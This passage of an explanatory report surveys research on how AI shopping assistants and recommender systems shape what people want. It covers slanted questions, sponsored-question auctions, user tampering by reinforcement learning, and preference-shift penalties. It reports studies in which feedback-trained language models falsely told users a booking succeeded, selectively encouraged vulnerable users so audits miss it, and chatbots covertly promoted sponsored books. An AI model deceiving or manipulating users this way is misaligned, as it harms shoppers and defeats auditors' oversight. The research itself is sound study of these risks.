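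An assistant that only asks questions and follows orders therefore serves inexperienced shoppers badly. The novice hiker needs someone to bring up boot width, and he will want something different afterwards. So an auditor can't treat a large change in someone's stated wishes as evidence of steering, because the best assistants by CoShop's standards would cause many such changes.

CoPref fixes in advance what each shopper would want and assumes that she never forgets or revises a preference, so it leaves out some of what can go wrong. But the assistant does choose which features to bring up. Even the most successful model helped shoppers form only 54% of their preferences on average, and a company could have a financial interest in which preferences those are.

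### Asking about one product's strengths

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether an assistant could favour a sponsor through its question alone. In each case, an AI model saw two products and asked a simulated shopper which of two features mattered more to her. The shopper answered truthfully from preferences Li had fixed beforehand. A separate recommender then used the catalogue, the question and the answer to choose a product. It didn't know which product was sponsored, so the sponsorship could affect its choice only through the question.

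Li gave the model that wrote the questions three different instructions. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful trade-off between the products. In the mild commercial instruction, Li told the model that the platform would benefit if one product sold, but that the model should remain helpful. The targeted instruction was to ask about the sponsored product's greatest strength and leave out its rival's.

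The recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%) after neutral questions, 16 after mildly commercial ones and 28 (70%) after targeted ones. The sponsored product was the better choice in 16 cases, which accounts for the 40%. After targeted questions, the recommender chose it in those 16 cases and in 12 others where the shopper would have been better off with the other product. Instructing the model to ask mildly commercial questions changed no choices, because it still asked about both products' strengths in 39 of the 40 cases.

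The experiment shows that selective questions can work, but it doesn't show that any company uses them. Li invented the shoppers' preferences and used the same simple trade-off between two items in every product category. The null result comes from only one model and one mild instruction, but it counts against the idea that an assistant will start asking slanted questions as soon as it is told that its owner earns money from a product.

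One of Li's examples uses headphones. Pair A costs 103 and pair B costs 114, and both are within budget. Each pair has a score out of 10 for three features. The example doesn't name the first, and the others are comfort and battery life. A scores 9, 4 and 6, while B scores 4, 10 and 6. With *w* for the weight a shopper gives each feature and *s* for its score, the value of a pair to her is

*w*₁*s*₁/10 + *w*₂*s*₂/10 + *w*₃*s*₃/10 − (price − lowest price)/400

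B costs 11 more than A, so it loses 0.0275. Two shoppers have opposite priorities:

| | Weights for first feature, comfort, battery life | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper 1 | 0.68, 0.22, 0.10 | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| Shopper 2 | 0.22, 0.68, 0.10 | 0.530 | 0.801 |

For shopper 1, for instance, B is worth 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 0.0275, or about 0.525.

The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Both shoppers truthfully answer comfort, because neither cares much about battery life. The recommender then chooses B for both of them. Shopper 2 gets the right headphones, but shopper 1 loses nearly a third of the value she would have got from A.

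The recommender's choice is reasonable given the information it has. Suppose it starts by treating every combination of weights as equally likely, so each feature's average weight is one third. Given that comfort matters more than battery life, its estimates become one half for comfort and one sixth for battery life. The first feature stays at one third because nobody mentioned it. With those weights, B scores about 0.71 and A scores 0.60. If the assistant had asked the shoppers to compare the first feature with comfort, they would have given opposite answers and each would have received the right pair.

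The transcripts for the two shoppers are identical, so an auditor can't tell from them which shopper the assistant served well. Li could tell only because the test stored the shoppers' preferences separately. An auditor can still notice what the assistant didn't ask. Li had an AI model grade 20 of the targeted conversations. It rated the recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer in all 20, even though five of the shoppers ended up clearly worse off, but it failed all 20 on whether the question covered the main trade-off.

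Li also tested a system that asked a second, neutral question whenever the first answer left too much uncertainty. It did so in 60% of the targeted cases, and the shoppers' average loss fell to almost nothing. Asking the neutral question first worked just as well and took less of their time.

Li's simulated shoppers end up with the wrong product but keep the same preferences, whereas real shoppers' preferences might change. In a controlled experiment with an earlier kind of recommendation tool, people gave more weight to the features the tool included when they chose what to buy. Being asked about comfort could therefore make shopper 1 care more about it, and she might then be pleased with B. For the headphones shopper with $90 in mind, a judge would want to know whether the assistant asked only about noise cancellation or also about something the cheaper pair did better, such as weight or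 battery life.

### Selling the question

Li wrote the targeted instruction by hand, but a platform could also let advertisers pay for questions. Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025), in *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, worked out how an auction for these questions might run. All three work at Google Research, and one is also at Purdue University. In their example, somebody asks about running shoes, and the platform can show one clickable suggestion before it shows an ad. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50, and another sells road shoes for beginners and values a sale at $30.

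Suppose the platform suggests "I am looking for trail running shoes". Half of users click, and showing them the trail ad is worth $30 on average, because 60% of them buy. The other half see the road ad, which is worth $18, so the suggestion is worth $24 per user. A narrower suggestion, "I am an experienced trail runner", gets clicks from a quarter of users. The ad is worth $45 for them and $12 for everyone else, or $20.25 on average, so the platform chooses the first suggestion.

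In this case the auction also helps the user, since trail runners want trail shoes. But the calculation includes only the ads' value to advertisers. A question about foot width would add nothing to the total if it didn't change either advertiser's chance of a sale, even if it would prevent blisters. Advertisers would pay for questions that identify likely customers, which won't always be the questions that help people choose well.

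The design of the auction matters too. The researchers proved that a simple design, auctioning the question first and the ad afterwards, can go arbitrarily badly. In their example, there are 100 kinds of shoppers and 100 sellers, with a different seller best suited to each kind. A question that reveals exactly what the shopper wants would let the platform show everyone the right ad. But two sellers suit each shopper almost equally well, so they bid against each other until the winner keeps almost no profit. The sellers therefore bid very little for the revealing question, and a question that reveals nothing wins. The platform then shows everyone an ad that suits only about three shoppers in a hundred. The researchers recommend a single combined auction for the question and the ad.

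They also say that letting advertisers steer conversations would need the utmost care, and that they are not describing their employers' plans. Some companies have already tried versions of this. Perplexity tried sponsored follow-up questions but has reportedly phased them out, according to Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. Amazon currently uses sponsored prompts, although it doesn't take separate bids for them.

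### What advertisers can pay to change

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between the probability that a product is recommended or chosen with a commercial intervention and the probability without it. In Li's experiment, the targeted question's influence is 70% minus 40%, or 30 percentage points. They then sort interventions into four tiers according to what they change:

1. **Product mentions.** The assistant names a particular product.
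2. **Framing.** The assistant makes a category or a way of looking at the problem more prominent. For example, a treadmill maker might pay for advice that everyone should own a good treadmill.
3. **Redirection.** The assistant steers the user towards a next step, such as a link or a follow-up question.
4. **Preference shaping.** The assistant changes what the user cares about, usually over many conversations.

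Qiu and Mei argue that influence gets harder to detect with each tier, while companies and researchers have concentrated on the first tier. A company can put a "Sponsored" label next to a product, but it has nowhere to put one when the assistant avoids a question because the answer would favour a rival.

Their definition also needs a neutral question as a baseline. Li could easily write one because there were only two products, each with one clear advantage. A real shop may sell hundreds of headphones that differ in thirty ways, and almost any question will favour some of them. An auditor would have to compare the assistant's questions with those it asks when nobody is paying, and even those might favour brands that were common in its training data.

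### Choosing the shortlist

The best-known trick for influencing a choice from a shortlist is to add a decoy, an option clearly worse than the one the seller is promoting. To sell the $160 headphones, an assistant might list them beside a $175 pair with weaker noise cancellation. The $175 pair makes the $160 pair look like a bargain but doesn't make the $90 pair look any better. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and have found it in many laboratory experiments.

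The attraction effect seems much weaker in real shops. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues tested it on a working flight comparison site that recommended the cheapest and the fastest flight (*No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, 2022). They added a decoy, a third recommendation that was clearly worse than one of these flights but not the other. Across more than 140,000 searches, the decoy generally didn't increase the share of people choosing the flight it was meant to promote.

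Laboratory results may depend on how researchers present the options. *The Limits of Attraction* reports 19 studies with products that people could see or experience for themselves. The decoy effect appeared when numbers represented the products' qualities, but not otherwise. A comparison table in a chat looks more like the numerical experiments, so decoys might work better there. But flight prices and durations are numbers too, and the decoys on the flight site had no general effect.

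Leaving a good product off a shortlist influences the choice more reliably than adding a bad one, because the shopper can't pick the missing product from the list and may never learn that it exists. Auditors should therefore spend more time looking for good products that are missing than for bad ones that may have been added.

### Describing the products

An assistant can also change a choice without saying anything false, by stating a fact about some products and not others. According to *Incomplete Information Consumer Choice*, buyers tend to rely more on features they can compare across every option, and to interpret missing information in favour of the product that does best on them. If an assistant rates all three pairs of headphones for noise cancellation but gives the weight of only one, noise cancellation will probably matter more to the shopper. The shopper may also assume that the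 pair with the best noise cancellation is light enough.

Wording can matter even when the facts are the same. Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to promote products outright, but Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*. They asked 529 people to choose one of four instant coffees or one of four hotels. All four options matched the person's stated wishes about equally well, but two were more sustainable than the others. For each option, an AI model wrote two sentences explaining why it suited the person.

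One group read only about how the options matched their wishes. A second group also read a plain fact about sustainability, such as that a coffee came in recyclable packaging. A third group read the fact presented as a benefit, and a fourth read it together with a statement about what other customers choose. The second group made almost the same choices as the first, but 69% of the third group and 67% of the fourth chose a sustainable option.

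This doesn't show that the wording changed anybody's tastes. Describing a benefit may instead change people's beliefs by teaching them what recyclable packaging achieves. The options were also equally good on everything people had asked for, so even a small influence could decide their choice. The wording would probably have less effect on somebody who already had a clear favourite.

People also rated the experience higher when they read the plain fact, even though it didn't change their choices. A company that relies on satisfaction scores could therefore miss which wording influences its customers. Halimeh and colleagues used their method for a cause that many people support, but an assistant could use the same kinds of sentences to promote whichever hotel pays the highest commission.

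### Telling shoppers what kind of people they are

The label "Best for commuters" describes this shopper as well as the headphones if the assistant chose it for her. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports four studies showing that targeted adverts can change how people see themselves. When people realise that a company chose an advert because of their past behaviour, they treat it as a judgement about who they are.

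Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes an experiment with 188 students. After browsing the web for ten minutes, they all saw the same ad for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on details such as age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely to say that the ad implied they had sophisticated tastes in food and that they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Telling students that the ad was based on details such as age and gender had no such effect on their interest in the coupon.

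The new self-image can also affect other choices. In another study, people who believed that their behaviour had prompted an ad for an environmentally friendly product saw themselves as greener and became more interested in donating to an environmental charity. This looks more like a change of taste than a change of belief about one product. However, the label had to be plausible. Ads for outdoor products did not change the self-image of people who had no interest in the outdoors.

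A shopping assistant could meet both conditions more easily than an ad. Few people recognise the small icon that marks targeted ads, but an assistant can say that it chose the headphones because the shopper listens to podcasts on the train. She does take the train, so the label "commuter" fits. This explanation makes the assistant more transparent, but it could also strengthen its influence over how she sees herself. The studies tested ads rather than assistants, so this is a conjecture, but they suggest that Qiu and Mei's fourth tier can begin with a single message. An assistant that remembers her as a commuter can repeat that message the next time she shops.

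## Tracing how repeated recommendation and training change tastes

Suppose the headphones shopper goes back to the same shop a month later. Because she bought a noise-cancelling pair, the recommender system raises its estimate of her interest in quiet products and puts a quiet kettle near the top of her page. When she clicks on it, the estimate rises again, and products that sell on colour or price no longer appear on the page. This is a feedback loop in which the system updates its model of her based on how she responds to what it shows her, and the updated model narrows what she sees next.

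The system may be learning a shopper's unchanging taste for quiet products, or her taste may be growing because she keeps seeing them. Either way, she clicks on them more as the weeks pass, so it's impossible to tell from the shop's records alone which is happening.

### How a small lead grows

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models mathematically how a user's tastes change as she clicks on or passes over recommended items. Each user has a number for her interest in each item or category. At zero, she is as likely to click as not, and a higher number makes a click more likely. For many items, a click raises her interest a little, and passing over the item lowers it by the same amount.

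Suppose each click raises a user's interest by 0.01 and each showing without a click lowers it by 0.01. A user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so each showing raises her interest by 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01, or about 0.005 on average. A user with an interest of −1 clicks only 27% of the time, so her interest falls by the same amount on average. If a user starts at zero, a few chance clicks early on can decide whether her interest rises or falls.

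The researchers call an interest degenerate if it moves away from its starting point without limit. A weakly degenerate interest may return between excursions, while a strongly degenerate one leaves for good. Weak degeneracy requires only that the item keeps appearing and that there is some level above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest is limited in size and that, at both extremes, interest moves further outwards on average.

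In a simulation, five recommenders each showed users five items at a time. One chose items at random, and the other four quickly narrowed their selection to the five items that reinforced interest most. A recommender with perfect knowledge of users' interests drove those interests to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn from clicks and sometimes tried unfamiliar items. Better predictions can therefore make the feedback loop worse. Adding some random recommendations usually slows the loop, but can also speed it up by uncovering the items whose appeal grows fastest. Continually adding new items was the more dependable remedy, because no single item then has to appear repeatedly.

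The new products that online shops constantly add don't necessarily keep tastes from narrowing, because an "item" in this model can be a whole category. Fifty new pairs of headphones, for example, don't help if all of them are noise-cancelling. The model leaves out friends, rival shops and running out of money, any of which could stop an interest from growing. The studies of real services that Jiang and colleagues review disagree about how much tastes narrow.

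Many recommenders are designed as if users' tastes never change. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed what happens when such a system serves users whose tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, the system still learns their preferences correctly, although it has helped to form them. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a recommender left people's tastes unchanged. Systems that relied more on their current best guess and experimented less could also push users' preferences apart.

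### Why changing the customer can pay

The recommender described so far picks whatever the user is likely to click on now, and any change in her taste is a side effect. Reinforcement learning can make changing her taste a way to get more clicks. In this method, software tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a total reward over many steps. For a recommender, the reward might be the number of clicks over several weeks.

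A hypothetical customer of a clothes shop likes plain jumpers. If the shop shows her plain jumpers, she clicks an average of 0.6 times per visit. If it pushes seasonal fashion instead, she averages 0.4 clicks per visit for the first three visits. After that, she has acquired a taste for seasonal fashion and averages 0.8 clicks per visit, because there is always something new to look at.

| | Plain jumpers | Seasonal fashion |
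|---|---|---|
| Five visits | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8 |
| Ten visits | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.8 |

The two strategies tie at six visits, and from the seventh onwards changing her taste yields more clicks. Nobody at the shop has to intend this change, because the engineers ask for as many clicks as possible over ten visits, and a customer who has become easier to satisfy clicks more.

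Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender system changing users' preferences to increase its own reward. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect users' preferences and would get more reward by doing so. The system actually tampers if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

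To test whether this happens, they simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever she sees an article from the other side, she becomes more likely to click on her own side's articles. The researchers based this rule loosely on studies of polarisation on social media.

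The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out articles to find out which side the user was on. It then showed her mostly articles from the opposing side, although she rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it switched to articles from her own side, which she now clicked on more often. It did the same with partisan users who were not part of its training, but it showed the centrist what he already liked, because no article could change his preferences.

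The most worrying result is that the recommender gained little by manipulating users. A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whatever had worked best, earned similar rewards. Training still kept producing the manipulative strategy, so a company can't assume that tampering will appear only where it is very profitable.

Companies including YouTube and Facebook have used reinforcement learning for recommendations. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a design in which a language model predicts how a particular user would respond to an item, given everything that user has seen and done. Each predicted response is added to that history and can affect the next prediction. The recommender can then train on a simulated user, but this is not evidence that the system changes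 anyone's tastes.

### Why looking only at the next click isn't enough

In the jumper example, a system that plans five visits ahead leaves the customer's taste alone. An obvious safeguard is to shorten the system's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up its reward, until it counts only the next click.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this safeguard can fail even when nobody changes the reward. In their simple test, a learner chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect, and a basic learner of this kind did.

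The researchers then applied population-based training, a common technique that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners now cooperated. Each one still counted only the current round, but those that happened to cooperate had better scores when learners were chosen for copying. The researchers describe the incentive as present all along but hidden from the learner until the selection process revealed it.

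Something similar could happen in a shop that doesn't use reinforcement learning. Suppose the shop tests twenty recommenders, each optimized only for the next click, and keeps the one with the highest sales after three months. The shop is then selecting for sales over three months, so a recommender that happens to make customers easier to sell to during that time has an advantage.

In a simulation of news recommendations, population-based training made predictions more accurate but made users' interests change faster and further. It also changed who the users were, because readers the system served badly stopped coming. An auditor could easily confuse these two effects. If a shop's customers seem to care more about premium brands than they did last year, some may have changed their minds, or the thrifty ones may have left.

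Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners between environments, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from a change it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A short horizon can also encourage harmful influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using what they call Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a situation by its possible states, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The dynamic version adds the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same recommendation can be worth −1 to her now and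 +1 after her θ changes.

They then define influence by comparison with the natural reward evolution, which is how θ would develop, and with what probabilities, if the system took no action. A system influences the person if θ develops differently from this baseline. It has an incentive to influence her if every strategy that maximises its reward influences her.

One of their theorems covers a simple case in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. A system that adds up moment-by-moment rewards has an incentive to cause the change if the long-run average reward afterward is higher than the best available without it and the system's horizon is long enough. In the jumper example, the average is 0.8 after the change and 0.6 without it, so the three slow visits can only delay the point at which changing the customer's preferences yields a higher total reward.

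Shortening the horizon helps because some kinds of influence take more steps than the system has, and others bring too little benefit within that time to be worthwhile. But it also leaves later harms out of account. A clickbait headline can win a click while making the reader less trusting. A system that counts only the immediate click will choose that headline every time, whereas one with a longer horizon has reason to avoid it. A shopping assistant that calls every product "perfect for you" could likewise be gaining sales now while losing the shopper's trust.

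### Estimating a shift before launch

If no horizon is safe, a company could instead predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before putting it online. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give a method for this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on records of what an existing system showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates each person's current preferences and uses them to predict the person's next choice. It then simulates how the same people would respond to the new recommender, adding each predicted choice to their history before predicting the next.

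The company also needs something to compare the result with. Ideally, it would know how people's preferences would develop if they could see everything on offer and weigh it up for themselves. Since no one has data on such people, the researchers use the preferences a person would develop if a recommender picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They also use the person's initial preferences. A recommender scores well on these measures if the items people choose from it would also have suited both their initial preferences and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

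Finally, a company can include both measures in the training reward, so that a recommender is penalised for moving people away from these baselines. The researchers tested this on simulated users, for whom some possible tastes were easier to satisfy than others. The figures below show total value over a session, measured against different versions of the user's preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural-shift preferences |
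|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained on long-run engagement scored highest on engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty fixed most of this problem but cut engagement by 30%. The researchers describe that loss as slight, though a company might consider it large.

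These results also assume perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change. When the researchers estimated this from records, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one, which is the comparison a company would need. But the estimates overstated the unpenalised system's score by natural-shift preferences, putting it at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. A company relying on these estimates could have concluded that a harmful recommender was mildly beneficial.

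Random recommendations are also an awkward baseline for a shop. If 80% of the headphones in its catalogue have noise cancellation, a random list will make noise cancellation seem normal too. The penalty also applies to good changes. An assistant that taught the novice hiker about boot widths would move him away from both baselines. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless systems.

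### Which version of the person to serve

The 2024 paper on Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes compares eight goals a system could have when people's preferences can change, and finds a fault in each.

| Name | Whose preferences the system serves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Pays the system to change her into someone easier to satisfy |
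| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so it gives the system a free hand |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences and can make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that path, and can still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
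| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

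The failure of initial reward is the least obvious, because a system can have reason to change her preferences even when it has no stake in her later ones. The paper adapts a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it once he becomes one. A system that serves his initial preferences will urge him to write poetry, which changes his preferences, and then keep him at it for as long as it can even though he now hates it.

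Existing systems most closely resemble the approaches that leave the most room for influencing people's preferences. A recommender trained on long-run clicks roughly serves whatever preferences a person has at each moment. Chatbots usually learn from people who compare finished answers. This resembles final reward, which judges results by the preferences a person ends up with, because an answer that persuades the person judging it counts as a good one.

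The researchers propose ParetoUD, in which "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability and "Pareto" means that no other acceptable strategy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. It would allow the assistant to tell the hiker about boot widths, assuming that his earlier and later selves would both rather avoid blisters. It would rule out changing the jumper customer's tastes if her present self would rather have no recommendations than three visits of fashion ones. That seems a sensible way to separate the two cases, but it gives no guidance on the moral question of whose preferences should count when a person's earlier and later selves truly disagree.

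### What happens to language models trained on user feedback

All these recommender studies use equations or simulated users, and the researchers wrote the rules for how tastes change. The studies show what a system would do if people responded in those ways. Experiments with language models go further because they test a real system, even when the users are simulated.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in almost all cases. In the closest of their four scenarios to shopping, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a thumbs-down if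 the assistant mentions it.

After several rounds of training, the assistant often said the booking had gone through. It also learned to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Casting doubt resembles the jumper example, because the assistant couldn't supply what the user wanted and earned a better rating by making her want it less.

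The researchers also tested what happens when few users reward a chatbot's bad behaviour. They simulated people confiding in a chatbot about problems such as drug use, and made only 2% of them gullible enough to reward it for encouraging the behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations with such a system will typically see only one or two vulnerable users, and has a 13% chance of seeing none.

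Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated ratings were deliberately easy to exploit, and in most scenarios every simulated user gave such ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how often the harmful behaviour would occur with real customers.

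*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot in commercial use whose developers tried training it on predictions of users' thumbs-up ratings and concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and saved it for the final answer. They also tended to give one at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. Training on these ratings therefore favoured long answers and flattery over questions. This would be a serious fault in a shopping assistant, because Saracay and colleagues' results suggest that inexperienced shoppers need more help working out what they want.

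Feedback can also carry tastes from one group of customers to another. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained two copies of the same language model on synthetic ratings. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They repeated this five times with each of three models. On survey questions not used in training, the two copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. In every run, the copy with the more Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

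Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since the researchers didn't train pairs of copies on the same audience for comparison. In a smaller test, though, the copies disagreed on 32% of questions when each learned only from its own audience and on 4% when both learned from everybody. If shopping assistants work the same way, an assistant popular with people who buy expensive gadgets could come to treat them as the normal choice and recommend them to a newcomer with $90 to spend. That is a conjecture, since the experiment was about politics. The experiment also didn't measure whether any user's views changed.

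### Profiles that lag behind the person

An assistant that remembers its users can also keep recommending things that suit tastes they have outgrown. Kasirzadeh and Evans noticed this problem with rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of each user's preferences. Such a system would have no incentive to manipulate users' preferences, but if a user became interested in politics on her own, it would still show her very little political content.

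People's preferences change even without an assistant. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them about new experiences they had planned. For each experience, participants named six preferences it might affect and rated them on a seven-point scale beforehand and two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Some of this may be noise, since people don't always give the same rating twice. Still, an auditor who finds that a shopper's preferences have changed over a few months can't assume that the assistant changed them.

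The researchers used these figures to build a test of whether assistants notice such changes. It has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. One user likes to explore ideas through open-ended questions, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed. The assistant later has to choose which of five replies suits her best. When a user's preference has changed, one of the replies usually matches the old preference.

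The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. All 25 were less accurate on preferences that had changed, but by less than three percentage points on average. Outdated beliefs therefore account for only part of the errors, because the models also struggled with preferences that had stayed the same.

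Better memory doesn't seem to solve the problem. For 200 of the questions, the researchers gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. When human readers were given the old preference and the conversation about the life event, a majority of three picked the intended new preference on 87% of the 60 questions they checked. Searching the history for relevant passages made results worse, because a conversation about a new job doesn't mention how somebody likes to receive advice.

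Most of the test conversations are about topics such as emotional support and storytelling, and shoppers may state their wishes more directly. But an outdated profile can do more harm in a shop, where it determines which products people see. Suppose the headphones shopper starts working from home and no longer needs to block out train noise. When she wants a replacement, the assistant still lists her as a commuter and shows her five noise-cancelling pairs. She picks one, and the purchase goes into her profile as more evidence that she cares about noise cancellation. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of entrenchment lock-in, and warn that retraining a system on a person's latest choices may not undo it, because the system helped keep those choices the same.

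She can help by telling the assistant that things have changed. When Li and colleagues added one sentence in which the user said so, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 22 percentage points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, but GPT-6 Astra still chose the wrong reply about half the time.

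## Measuring influence on a single purchase

Researchers can measure an assistant's influence on a single purchase fairly precisely by randomly giving people different assistants. During a ten-minute conversation, little changes except what the assistant shows and tells the shopper, whereas over several months her preferences can change for many reasons. Experiments with books, clothes and index funds show that assistants can change what people choose and how much they spend. It is harder to tell from these experiments whether the assistants changed what people want.

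### Designing the experiment

Salvi and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments in January and February 2026. They recruited 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States and asked each to choose one book to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles with an average price of $7.40.

Whenever a participant made a request, the system found matching books and randomly chose a fifth of them to be sponsored. In a real shop, sponsored products may sell well because of the promotion, or because companies promote products that people already like. Random assignment rules out the second explanation. If promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

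The next step is to vary the interface and the persuasion separately. One group used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books at the top. A second group used a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and gave each book its usual catalogue description. A third group used the same chat interface, but the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored book and let it write its own descriptions. Without the second group, the researchers could not have told whether people were responding to the chatbot's arguments or to chatting itself.

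The plain chatbot is an imperfect comparison because it wrote no descriptions. This probably makes little difference to the result, since even-handed descriptions would not have favoured a book that the system had picked at random.

Researchers then need to record more than the choice, because someone might click on the promoted book either because she has come to want it or just to finish the task. Salvi and colleagues therefore let participants swap their book for a $1 bonus. They also asked whether participants had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books it favoured. These questions have to come after the choice of book, since asking them earlier would make people wary.

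Finally, the researchers told everyone which books had been sponsored and again offered them the choice between the book and the dollar. This tests whether people still want the book once they know how they came to choose it, which is close to Christman's standard. Debriefing the search group too shows how many people change their minds just because they are asked twice.

Two weeks after the first study, the researchers added two more groups, both with persuasive chatbots. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and labeled the promoted books "Sponsored". In the other group, they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. The researchers recruited everyone in the same way but didn't randomly assign people to the first or second study, so comparisons between the studies are slightly weaker than comparisons within them.

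### What people chose

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in keeping after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Plain chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
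| Persuasive chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 4.4 points higher with a plain chatbot than with a search page, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share another 34.4 points. All five models tested were from 2025, and all were persuasive. The share ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but with only about 80 people per model, this isn't a reliable ranking.

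The warning and labels left most of the influence in place. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with them, with a margin of error from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. They may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book. Because this group got both a warning and labels, the experiment can't separate their effects.

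The chatbot that hid its aim was less persuasive, but secrecy alone doesn't account for the 20-point drop. The researchers had also told this chatbot to keep its descriptions similar in length. The other persuasive chatbots wrote much more about the sponsored book, a method this instruction ruled out.

### How many buyers the chatbot diverted

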